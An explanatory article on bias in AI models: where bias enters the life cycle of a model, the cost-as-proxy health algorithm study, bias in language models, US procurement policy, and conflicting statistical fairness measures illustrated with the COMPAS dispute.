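# Fairness, bias mitigation and safety checks in building and deploying AI models

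## How a model is built and used, and where bias enters

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only partly from rules written by a programmer. Engineers collect past cases, such as loan applications and whether each applicant repaid, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those cases. The finished model takes a new case and returns a score, a label or a passage of text. Banks use such models to sort loan applicants, hospitals use them to find patients who need extra care, and employers use them to read CVs. Large language models, the kind used in chatbots, train on very large amounts of text and can then write, summarise and carry out tasks.

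AI models do not always treat people alike. Researchers found that commercial face-analysis software was much less accurate for dark-skinned women, and journalists found that a tool for rating criminal defendants wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. This is commonly called *bias*, a systematic error or skew in a model or its use that affects some groups differently from others. It matters most where the groups differ by a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Fairness checks test for such differences, while safety checks test whether a model can cause serious harm and whether its safeguards work. Both examine the results of decisions people made while building and deploying the model.

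### The stages, and who controls them

Fairness questions come up at every stage from the first idea for a model to its last update, but the questions and the people who can act on them change from stage to stage. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system through its life, an example that works well here with a few additions. Two organisations usually share the work. The *developer* ("provider" in EU law) builds the model or the system around it, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. A bank that writes its own software is both developer and deployer.

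Building a model starts with defining the task. A lender wants creditworthy customers, but creditworthiness isn't recorded directly, so somebody has to choose a recorded quantity as a stand-in, or *proxy*, such as whether past borrowers repaid. The quantity the model predicts is called the *target* or *label*, and the facts it predicts from, such as income and occupation, are called *features*. Somebody also has to decide whom the model is for, such as everyone in the state, people who have applied for loans before, or people with credit cards. The developer usually makes these choices, though a deployer that commissions a system may specify them. The main fairness question is whether the target means the same thing for every group.

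The team next collects and labels data. It gathers records on some of the people the model is meant for, fills gaps in their credit histories and combines detailed job titles into broad groups. Often it uses a dataset that someone else compiled instead. At this stage, the team has to ask who is missing from the data. A lender, for example, has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted.

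In training, the developer picks a type of model and an *objective*, a formula that adds up the model's errors, and the computer searches for the version with the smallest total. Because the total includes everyone's errors, a group with few members has little effect on the result. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a developer with 1,000 past cases uses 600 to train the model and 100 to compare versions, and holds back 300 for a final test.

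Evaluation uses the 300 cases held back and often public test sets, or *benchmarks*, as well. Evaluators have to choose which errors to count, because applicants worry about being refused a loan they could repay, while the lender worries about customers who default. If one applicant in twenty has a disability, the final test includes only about fifteen such people, too few to tell a fair model from a mildly unfair one. Somebody then uses the results, along with tests for harmful capabilities if the model is a powerful general one, to make the *release decision* on whether people may use the model. The developer runs most of these tests, but a deployer can run its own before it buys the model.

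Integration turns a model into a product. The loan model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and someone must choose the cut-off above which applications are approved, design the screen that shows loan officers the result, and decide whether to give refused applicants a way to object. Control often passes from the developer to another firm at this stage. The developer may supply the score and leave the cut-off to the bank, or a third firm may build the product for both. In daily use, the deployer is in charge. Its staff decide whether to follow or overrule the recommendation, and its customers may differ greatly from the people in the training data.

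Later updates raise all of these questions again. When a developer retrains the model on newer records or replaces it, the deployer may not notice. The model's past decisions have also shaped those records, because people it refused have no repayment history to add. Buyers have begun to ask for warning of changes. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, issued new contract terms in autumn 2026. Will (2026) writes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the terms give a supplier seven calendar days to report any material change that materially increases bias in a language model's outputs or weakens its safeguards.

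When control is split, the organisation that answers for a decision may be unable to see or change the choices behind it. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to federal agencies, notes that agencies often buy language models through resellers and software integrators. What an agency can find out then depends on how willing the original developer is to help. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), the response of a contractors' trade group to GSA's draft terms, argues that a firm that merely integrates a model generally cannot guarantee the model's neutrality. Contractors have an interest in making this argument, but the government's own account as a buyer agrees with it.

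The people a system judges do not control any stage. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, call them passive stakeholders, meaning people whom a system may substantially affect but who have no part in building or running it.

### Refusals and stereotypes

The harms these people can suffer are usually divided into two kinds. A harm of *allocation* withholds something, such as a job, a loan or a place in a treatment programme. A harm of *representation* stigmatises or stereotypes a group, as when every nurse in a language model's stories is a woman. Suresh and Guttag note that harms of allocation get most of the attention, because people can measure them and more readily recognise them as harm. A researcher can count refused loans, but it is far less clear what to count in a story, or how much damage any one story does.

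Dividing harms into allocation and representation leaves some out. Tantalaki and colleagues use a longer list, taken from earlier research, that adds poor service for some groups, damage to people's relationships, privacy or control over their lives, and damage to society at large, such as entrenched inequality. Poor service deserves its own category because it can happen without anyone being refused something or insulted. For example, when speech-recognition software fails on a woman's accent, she has to keep repeating herself.

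### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag sort harms by the point at which they enter. Their framework lists seven sources of harm, and they kept the word "bias" in each name mainly because the field was used to it. The sources overlap, and one system can have several.

*Historical bias* enters before anyone collects data. Even with perfectly sampled and measured data, a model can do harm if the world the data reflects is or was unjust. The standard example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They are computed from large bodies of text, and they associate "nurse" with words for women and "engineer" with words for men. Embeddings computed from one decade's text reflect that decade's prejudices. Translation programs and chatbots that rely on embeddings can pass these stereotypes on.

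*Representation bias* arises during data collection, when the sample contains too little data on a group the model will later be used on. A team can sample the wrong population, for example by using records from Boston to build a tool for Indianapolis, or thirty-year-old records from Boston to build a tool for Boston today. It can also sample the right population but collect little data on a small group within it. Pregnant people might be 5% of the adults a medical dataset is meant to represent, and even a perfect sample would leave them at 5%. Or the team can sample unevenly, as when data on an infectious disease cover only the patients ill enough to come in for tests. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its pictures from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did significantly worse on some subjects,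 including bridegrooms, when the pictures came from countries such as Pakistan or India.

*Measurement bias* arises when people choose and record targets and features, so it can enter during both task definition and data collection. The proxy used for a target or feature can be too crude, like a grade average that stands for success at college. People can also collect it differently for different groups. For example, a factory that monitors one site more closely than the others will record more errors there, and may then monitor it even more closely. The proxy's accuracy can also vary between groups, as it does for diagnoses when doctors misjudge some patients' pain. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, relied on data of this sort. Its users care about crime, but the records contain arrests, and because police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily,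 the same conduct leads to more arrests there.

*Aggregation bias* arises in training, when one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things. Researchers who studied Twitter posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired members of the community to interpret them. Some phrases that would convey aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, and some emojis had local meanings that general-purpose software would miss.

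*Learning bias* also arises in training, from the objective or the method. For example, differentially private training limits how much the model can reveal about any single record, but it also weakens the influence of rare kinds of record, which lowers accuracy on under-represented groups. Pruning makes a model more compact but has a similar side effect, because a model with limited capacity mostly retains what is useful for the most frequent cases.

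*Evaluation bias* is a fault in the test. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common face benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% in another, IJB-A. A 30% error rate on 4.4% of the images lowers overall accuracy by only 1.3 points, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy will hardly notice. A bad benchmark also affects more than one product, because every developer who competes on it has the same incentive to neglect the groups it underrepresents.

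*Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a model's makers designed it to solve and the way people use it. For example, judges have used tools that predict future crime to help decide how long a sentence should be. People can make this bias worse by deferring too readily to a score or by reading it as confirmation of what they already thought.

Suresh and Guttag also write the process as a chain of functions, which makes the differences between the biases exact. Let X and Y be the things one would like to know, such as a patient's true condition and true need. A sampling function *s* picks some people from the population, and two measuring functions, *r* and *t*, turn X and Y into recorded proxies, X′ and Y′. Training finds a function *f* that predicts Y′ from X′, and an evaluation function *k* measures how well *f* performs. A final function *h* combines the prediction with whatever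 else the decision-maker knows to produce the decision. Historical bias is in X and Y themselves, representation bias in *s* or the population it samples from, and measurement bias in *r* and *t*. Aggregation and learning bias are in *f*, evaluation bias in *k* or the test data, and deployment bias in *h*. Fixing one function doesn't fix the others. For example, adding more people to a dataset changes *s*, but if the fault is in *t*, the new records will have the same fault.

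### Cost as a stand-in for need

Outsiders can rarely study measurement bias directly, because companies keep their models' inputs and targets private. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the inputs, target, scores and outcomes for a commercial product used across the United States. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million Americans a year. Hospitals used the product to find patients with complex needs for "care management" programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th.

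The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether a given score meant the same thing in both groups. In symbols, with R for the score and Y for the outcome of interest, they tested whether

E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black],

that is, whether patients with equal scores have equal outcomes on average. With illness as Y, the equation failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of conditions depends on doctors' diagnoses, which may miss more in one group than in another, so it matters that laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings agreed. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

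The equation nearly held when Y was cost, the target the developer had chosen. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. All the patients had insurance, but the paper lists other obstacles to care, including transport, the demands of jobs and children, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but leaving it out did not prevent the bias.

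The study estimated the size of the gap by simulating a correction. It replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relies on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is information no model has in advance, so the people who often quote 46.5% as what a better model would achieve are mistaken.

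As a more realistic fix, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different target, and looked at the patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model.

| Target of the model | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
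| Avoidable cost (emergency visits, hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing only the target almost doubled the Black share of patients selected. The new target does worse for a hospital that cares mainly about money, because the patients it selects account for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose, which the hospital has to decide because it can't be determined from the data.

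Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores. The difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. If the hospital had enrolled the patients with the most predicted illnesses in each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

The researchers then took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on its own records of 3,695,943 insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result comes from past records. The paper describes a plan to put such a target into the product but has no data on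 what happened to patients afterwards. A better target can also be found with far fewer records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared the same kinds of target on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available.

### When the data is accurate

Suresh and Guttag object to the common explanation that models treat groups unequally because "the data is biased". They argue that this phrase treats data as a finished object, separate from the process that produced it, and that some faults do not lie in the data at all. In their hypothetical example, a medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. Her co-worker has a hiring model that rates women low, so he adds more records of women too, but this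 makes no difference. His model is trained to predict ratings by human assessors, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. "The data is biased" describes both cases, so it does not show which remedy will work.

The phrase "biased data" fits the health-risk algorithm even less well, since the cost figures were correct. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) identifies the decisive problem as a misalignment between target and proxy, and adds that a conventional check of whether cost was a reliable measure would have cleared the model. The records do reflect an injustice, since unequal access to care kept costs low, and Obermeyer and colleagues themselves describe the remedy as a change to the data, specifically to the labels. But in that sense "biased data" includes true records of an unequal world, and an engineer who hears the phrase will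 look for errors to correct or gaps to fill, whereas the successful repair kept the same sample and inputs and changed what the model predicted.

Features can be accurate and still mislead. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a model of stroke risk in which colon-cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have nothing to do with strokes, but they indicate that a person sees doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who seldom do.

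Misuse is the clearest case of a problem that better data would not fix. Even if a tool predicted reoffending as well as possible from flawless records, a judge who used its score to lengthen a sentence would still be punishing a defendant for personal characteristics and for a crime that has not happened. The saying is therefore right about ImageNet's photographs but doesn't help with cost or sentencing.

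### Language models

Building a language model takes more stages and involves more people than building a loan model. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) compares the life cycles of traditional and generative models. A traditional model is trained directly on records for its one task, while a generative model first goes through *pre-training* on internet-scale data and then through further steps that prepare it for use.

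During pre-training, the model learns to continue text, much of it from the web, rather than to perform a particular task. Historical bias enters through the content of that text. Representation bias enters because some groups have written more of it than others. For example, speakers of a language with little presence online make up a small part of the sample, even if the language is widely spoken. The developer controls this stage, and buyers see little of it.

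*Post-training* comes next. Developers ask people to rate the model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts will be rated highly. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Suresh and Guttag's terms, a rating is a proxy for the quality of an answer, and it reflects what particular raters liked at the time. When raters from different groups disagree, predicting a single preference averages over their disagreement, which is another source of aggregation bias.

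Developers and deployers then add *system instructions*, fixed text that precedes whatever the user types. OMB asks about instructions from both, filters that block certain outputs, and fine-tuning by vendors who did not build the model. A single sentence in the system instructions can introduce bias. For example, an instruction to favour candidates who would suit a young team makes age a factor in every later answer, and testing the model without its system instructions would not reveal this.

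Many products also search a store of documents and paste the results into the model's input before it answers. Checks on the training data don't cover these *retrieved documents*. If a firm's assistant draws on twenty years of performance reviews, any biases the reviewers had enter the model's input, however well the model did on the developer's tests. The deployer owns the documents and may be the only one able to inspect them.

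An *agent* is a language model that acts through software by running searches, opening files and sending messages, with each result feeding into the next step. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to find twenty engineers and invite them to apply. The agent's search terms limit who can be on the list before it starts choosing among candidates. The records don't include engineers the search missed, so nobody can later work out what share of the women, or of the over-fifties, it passed over. A stereotype that would be a harm of representation in a chatbot's story can deny someone the chance of a job when it shapes an agent's search.

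All this moves responsibility towards the deployer. The developer of a general language model cannot define the task, as the developer of a loan model does, because it does not know whether a buyer will summarise cybersecurity incidents or screen tenants. The buyer therefore defines the task, which is the stage at which the health-risk algorithm went wrong. The developer can still describe what it has made. OMB tells agencies to request, at a minimum, an acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a channel for complaints about outputs, and a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found.

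### Competing meanings of "bias"

In every case so far, bias has meant a skew that affects groups of people unevenly. Many machine learning specialists have also long used the word in a neutral sense, for a method's built-in preference for some possible patterns over others. Without any such preference, a method could not generalise from examples.

Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, collected 6,520 articles on bias in AI and used software to group the abstracts by vocabulary. They sorted the resulting 18 topics into four themes: bias in algorithms, in data, in particular applications, and in a social and ethical sense. Two conceptions of bias appear across these themes. One is technical and concerns how the algorithm performs, with some papers treating bias as a statistical setting to tune. The other is sociotechnical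 and concerns what a design does to people. Word patterns in abstracts are indirect evidence of what researchers mean by bias, and because the articles are academic, they don't show how teams in companies understand it.

Evidence on practitioners is limited. For a doctoral thesis, *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who build or govern AI systems. They said that individual teams or companies set their own definitions of fairness. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the risk is that two teams in one firm could both report finding no bias when they had looked for different things. Maghool and Ceravolo offer a possible solution. They treat bias as deviation from a reference, which might be a data distribution, a professional standard or a social norm, so a claim of bias is incomplete unless the reference is specified. For example, the health-risk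 algorithm was unbiased when cost was the reference but badly biased when illness was.

Since 2025, US federal policy has also treated departures from political neutrality as bias. An executive order of July that year, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order rules out manipulating responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo to implement the order. The memo calls the two requirements "Unbiased AI Principles" and restates them without the words about DEI. It lets agencies ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations, such as a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. A *paired test* for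 discrimination also uses two inputs that differ in a single respect, but the difference is a cue to group membership, such as a name. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The two senses can conflict. GSA's draft contract terms of March 2026 gave DEI as an example of prohibited dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that officials might treat companies' tests for demographic bias, which state laws increasingly require of deployers, as ideological content. According to a summary by another law firm, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the June draft dropped the explicit reference to DEI and kept a duty to improve the detection and mitigation of "bias".

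GSA's current text, effective 19 October 2026, pulls back further. By Will's account, the term "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure a model that puts accuracy and objectivity first when users ask for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, with bias and ideology listed separately. It may also suspend use of the model at any time.

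The Pentagon still uses the earlier language. According to Harper, a memo dated 20 October 2026 reminded Pentagon purchasing officials that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and included templates for writing the Unbiased AI Principles into contracts. A company that sells the same model to civilian agencies and the armed forces may therefore have two contracts that both mention "bias" but attach different duties to it. OMB's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

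## Fairness measures and why they conflict

A claim that a model is biased has to be judged against a *fairness measure*, a number that compares how the model treats two or more groups. One example is the difference between the percentage of men it selects and the percentage of women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden discussed eleven such measures in 2021. The same model can be fair by one measure and biased by another. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces this problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that the definitions could not all hold at once.

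Suppose an employer uses a model to screen applicants from two groups, A and B, with 1,000 applicants each. In A, 500 applicants are qualified, and in B, 200 are. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts, is therefore 50% for A and 20% for B. The model selects 500 applicants from A, including 400 who are qualified, and 200 from B, including 160 who are qualified. Assume for now that everyone agrees on who is qualified.

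The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of qualified applicants whom the screen selects. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom it selects. *Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% | No |
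| True-positive rate | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% | Yes |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% | No |
| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% | Yes |
| Qualified share of those rejected | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% | No |

### Comparing groups

In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant is qualified, and Ŷ = 1 means the screen selects the applicant. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the screen selects an applicant from group A.

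Equal selection rates, also known as *demographic parity* or *statistical parity*, require

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The measure rests on the moral claim that both groups are equally entitled to the jobs, whatever the records show about their members' qualifications. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The screen fails it badly because B's selection rate is only 40% of A's. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

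In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro raise two objections to equal selection rates. An employer could choose carefully from group A and carelessly from group B and still satisfy the measure. If it picked 500 people from B at random, only about 100 of them would be qualified. The measure also rules out a perfect screen, which would select 500 people from A and 200 from B.

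Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that take qualifications into account. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true-positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

*Equal opportunity* is based on the view that qualified people deserve the same chance whichever group they belong to, and the screen satisfies it. *Equalized odds* also requires the equation to hold for Y = 0, so false-positive rates must be equal too. It is based on the view that both kinds of mistake should fall evenly on the groups. The screen fails this test because an unqualified applicant from A is four times as likely to get through as one from B. A perfect screen always passes both tests. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better data.

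Equal precision, or *predictive parity*, turns the question round and starts from the people selected:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

The moral case for predictive parity is that selection should indicate the same likelihood of being qualified in every group. If the people selected from B were less often qualified, managers would have a reason to discount them. The screen meets this standard because 20% of the people it selects from each group are unqualified. The false-positive rate is a different measure, the share of unqualified people who are selected. Readers often confuse the two, and even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false-positive rate as a share of the people selected. That definition would give 20% for both groups and hide the conflict between the measures.

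*Calibration* extends the idea of equal meaning to every value of a score R:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) for every r.

The health-risk study included a test of this kind, comparing Black and white patients with the same score. Some researchers use a stricter definition, in which 70% of the people who score 0.7 must be qualified in each group. Equal precision at one cut-off doesn't guarantee calibration. If "selected" and "rejected" are the only scores, the hiring screen has equal precision but isn't calibrated, because a rejected applicant from A is four times as likely to be qualified as a rejected applicant from B.

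### Comparing individuals

A group average can look fine while some individuals have a real grievance. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly. Their definition needs a function d(x, y) that states how different two people are for the task at hand, with 0 for no relevant difference. The model M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The requirement is

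D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

With the simplest choice of D, the chances of selection for two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points. A fixed cut-off breaks this rule because it gives an applicant just above it a 100% chance and an almost identical applicant just below it a 0% chance. The models that Dwork and colleagues consider can therefore choose partly at random.

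Most people agree that similar cases deserve similar treatment, but applying this principle requires a metric for similarity. In hiring, for example, the metric must determine whether a year's gap in a CV makes two applicants different. Without one, hiring figures cannot show whether a screening process treats similar applicants similarly. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one. They also proved that treating similar individuals similarly guarantees equal selection rates for two groups only if the groups, taken as wholes, are close together under the metric.

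Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group. For a member of A with recorded facts x, the condition is

P(Ŷ(G←A) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = y | X = x, G = A),

where Ŷ(G←B) is the decision the model would have made if the person had belonged to B. To work this out, the analyst needs a causal model, a set of equations that state which facts influence which others. The analyst infers the person's unrecorded background factors from the known facts, changes the group in the equations, and then recalculates everything that depends on it, including the decision.

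Under counterfactual fairness, group membership should not cause anybody's outcome. This is a stricter standard than a paired test, which changes only a cue such as a name. A counterfactual test also changes whatever group membership has influenced, perhaps the applicant's school or first job. A screen that ignores names could therefore pass the paired test and fail the counterfactual one.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car insurance example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race, even though its model doesn't use race. If the relationships are linear, adding race to the inputs removes the overcharge, because the model can then separate the two reasons for owning a red car.

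The answer depends on the causal model, and experts can disagree about which model is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that an analyst must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge how close each is to the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a deeper worry to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If such treatment is part of what it means to be a man or a woman, it is unclear what would stay the same when the analyst changes an applicant's sex.

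### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

The hiring screen has equal true-positive rates and equal precision but unequal false-positive rates, and a short calculation explains why. Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p is qualified. The screen correctly selects TPR × p × N people. For each correct selection it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, which at 80% precision is one mistake for every four correct choices. Multiplying the two gives the number of mistaken selections, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N unqualified applicants gives

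FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for B. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the difference comes from p/(1 − p), the ratio of qualified to unqualified applicants. The employer could raise B's false-positive rate to 20% by selecting 160 unqualified people from B instead of 40, but then only half of the people selected from B would be qualified.

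Chouldechova used this identity to prove that if two groups have equal precision at a given cut-off but different base rates, their false-positive rates and false-negative rates (1 − TPR) cannot both be equal at that cut-off. The conflict disappears if base rates are equal. It also disappears if precision is perfect, because the middle factor is then zero and neither group has any false positives. Perfect prediction, in which the screen also misses no qualified people, is one case of perfect precision. A screen that selected 400 people from A and 160 from B, all of them qualified, would also satisfy equal precision and equalized odds, even though it missed a fifth of the qualified people in each group.

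Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions: strict calibration within each group, equal average scores for the qualified people in the two groups, and equal average scores for the unqualified people. A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the available facts allow perfect prediction. The hiring figures show why. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let s be the average score of qualified applicants and u that of unqualified applicants, the same in both groups. Then

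0.5 = 0.5s + 0.5u and 0.2 = 0.2s + 0.8u.

The only solution is s = 1 and u = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist, though a poorly built model could still fail every test. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with human assessors would not avoid the conflict.

Equal selection rates conflict with equalized odds for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups had the same error rates, equal selection would require 0.5 × TPR + 0.5 × FPR = 0.2 × TPR + 0.8 × FPR, which holds only when TPR = FPR. The screen would then be as likely to pass an unqualified applicant as a qualified one. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh (2026) urges checking whether base rates differ before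 enforcing or relying on equal selection rates.

Even a longer list of measures cannot certify a model as fair. Smola and Smola proved that if the recorded facts are distributed differently in the two groups, a model can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another, even when base rates are equal. But under their theorem, any difference between the groups' data is a potential violation, including differences nobody would object to, such as how far applicants live from the office. The theorem does not establish whether the remaining differences matter morally.

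### The dispute over COMPAS

The modern debate began with a disagreement of this kind. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, falsely flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they followed 7,214 defendants for two years, counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

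| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two error rates. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, relied on precision, and its *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized the story, found that COMPAS was calibrated. Chouldechova confirmed that the tool was approximately calibrated and had roughly equal precision at the cut-off ProPublica used. She also found that the error rates remained significantly unequal at the higher cut-off some critics preferred.

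Both sides had described the same tool correctly. The identity shows that the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false-positive rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If white defendants had kept their base rate of 39% but had the same precision and true-positive rate as Black defendants, their false-positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below 45%. With equal precision, the two false-positive rates could have matched only if the tool had caught a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, or had flagged nobody wrongly.

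That doesn't excuse the gap, because a false positive here wrongly labels a person as dangerous, rather than benefiting them as it does in the hiring example. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple policy that gives defendants rated high-risk a heavier penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the heavier and lighter penalties. If the heavier sentence were a year longer, ProPublica's figures would mean about two and a half extra months for the average Black defendant who would not have reoffended.

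### Does the conflict make fairness arbitrary?

Some people conclude from these results that fairness is a matter of taste. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A fair model would satisfy every measure that expresses a sound moral claim, and all the measures above do.
2. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no model can satisfy them all.
3. In practice base rates usually differ, and prediction is imperfect.
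4. So every real model fails some measure, and somebody has to choose which ones it should meet.
5. Nothing but preference can guide that choice.
6. Therefore it is arbitrary to call one model fair and another unfair.

The mathematics supports only the second step, and Hedden denies the first. He argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires, because without it the same score would be different evidence about different people. On his view, the theorems reveal no conflict within fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives only as a sign of possible unfairness, since base rates also affect the ratio. If the measures are signs that something may be wrong, they can disagree without contradiction, and each failure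 is a reason to look further.

The claim that only preference can guide the choice is the weakest step in the argument, because the harm errors do differs from one decision to another. Suppose a court used COMPAS scores to offer drug treatment or housing support instead of to detain people. More false positives among Black defendants would then mean more help for people who didn't need it, and the complaint of unfairness would be much weaker. In hiring, a qualified person who is rejected loses a job, so applicants have good reason to insist on equal true-positive rates. They have less reason to care about equal false-positive rates, the measure the screen fails, though unqualified people in A do pass the screen more often than those in B.

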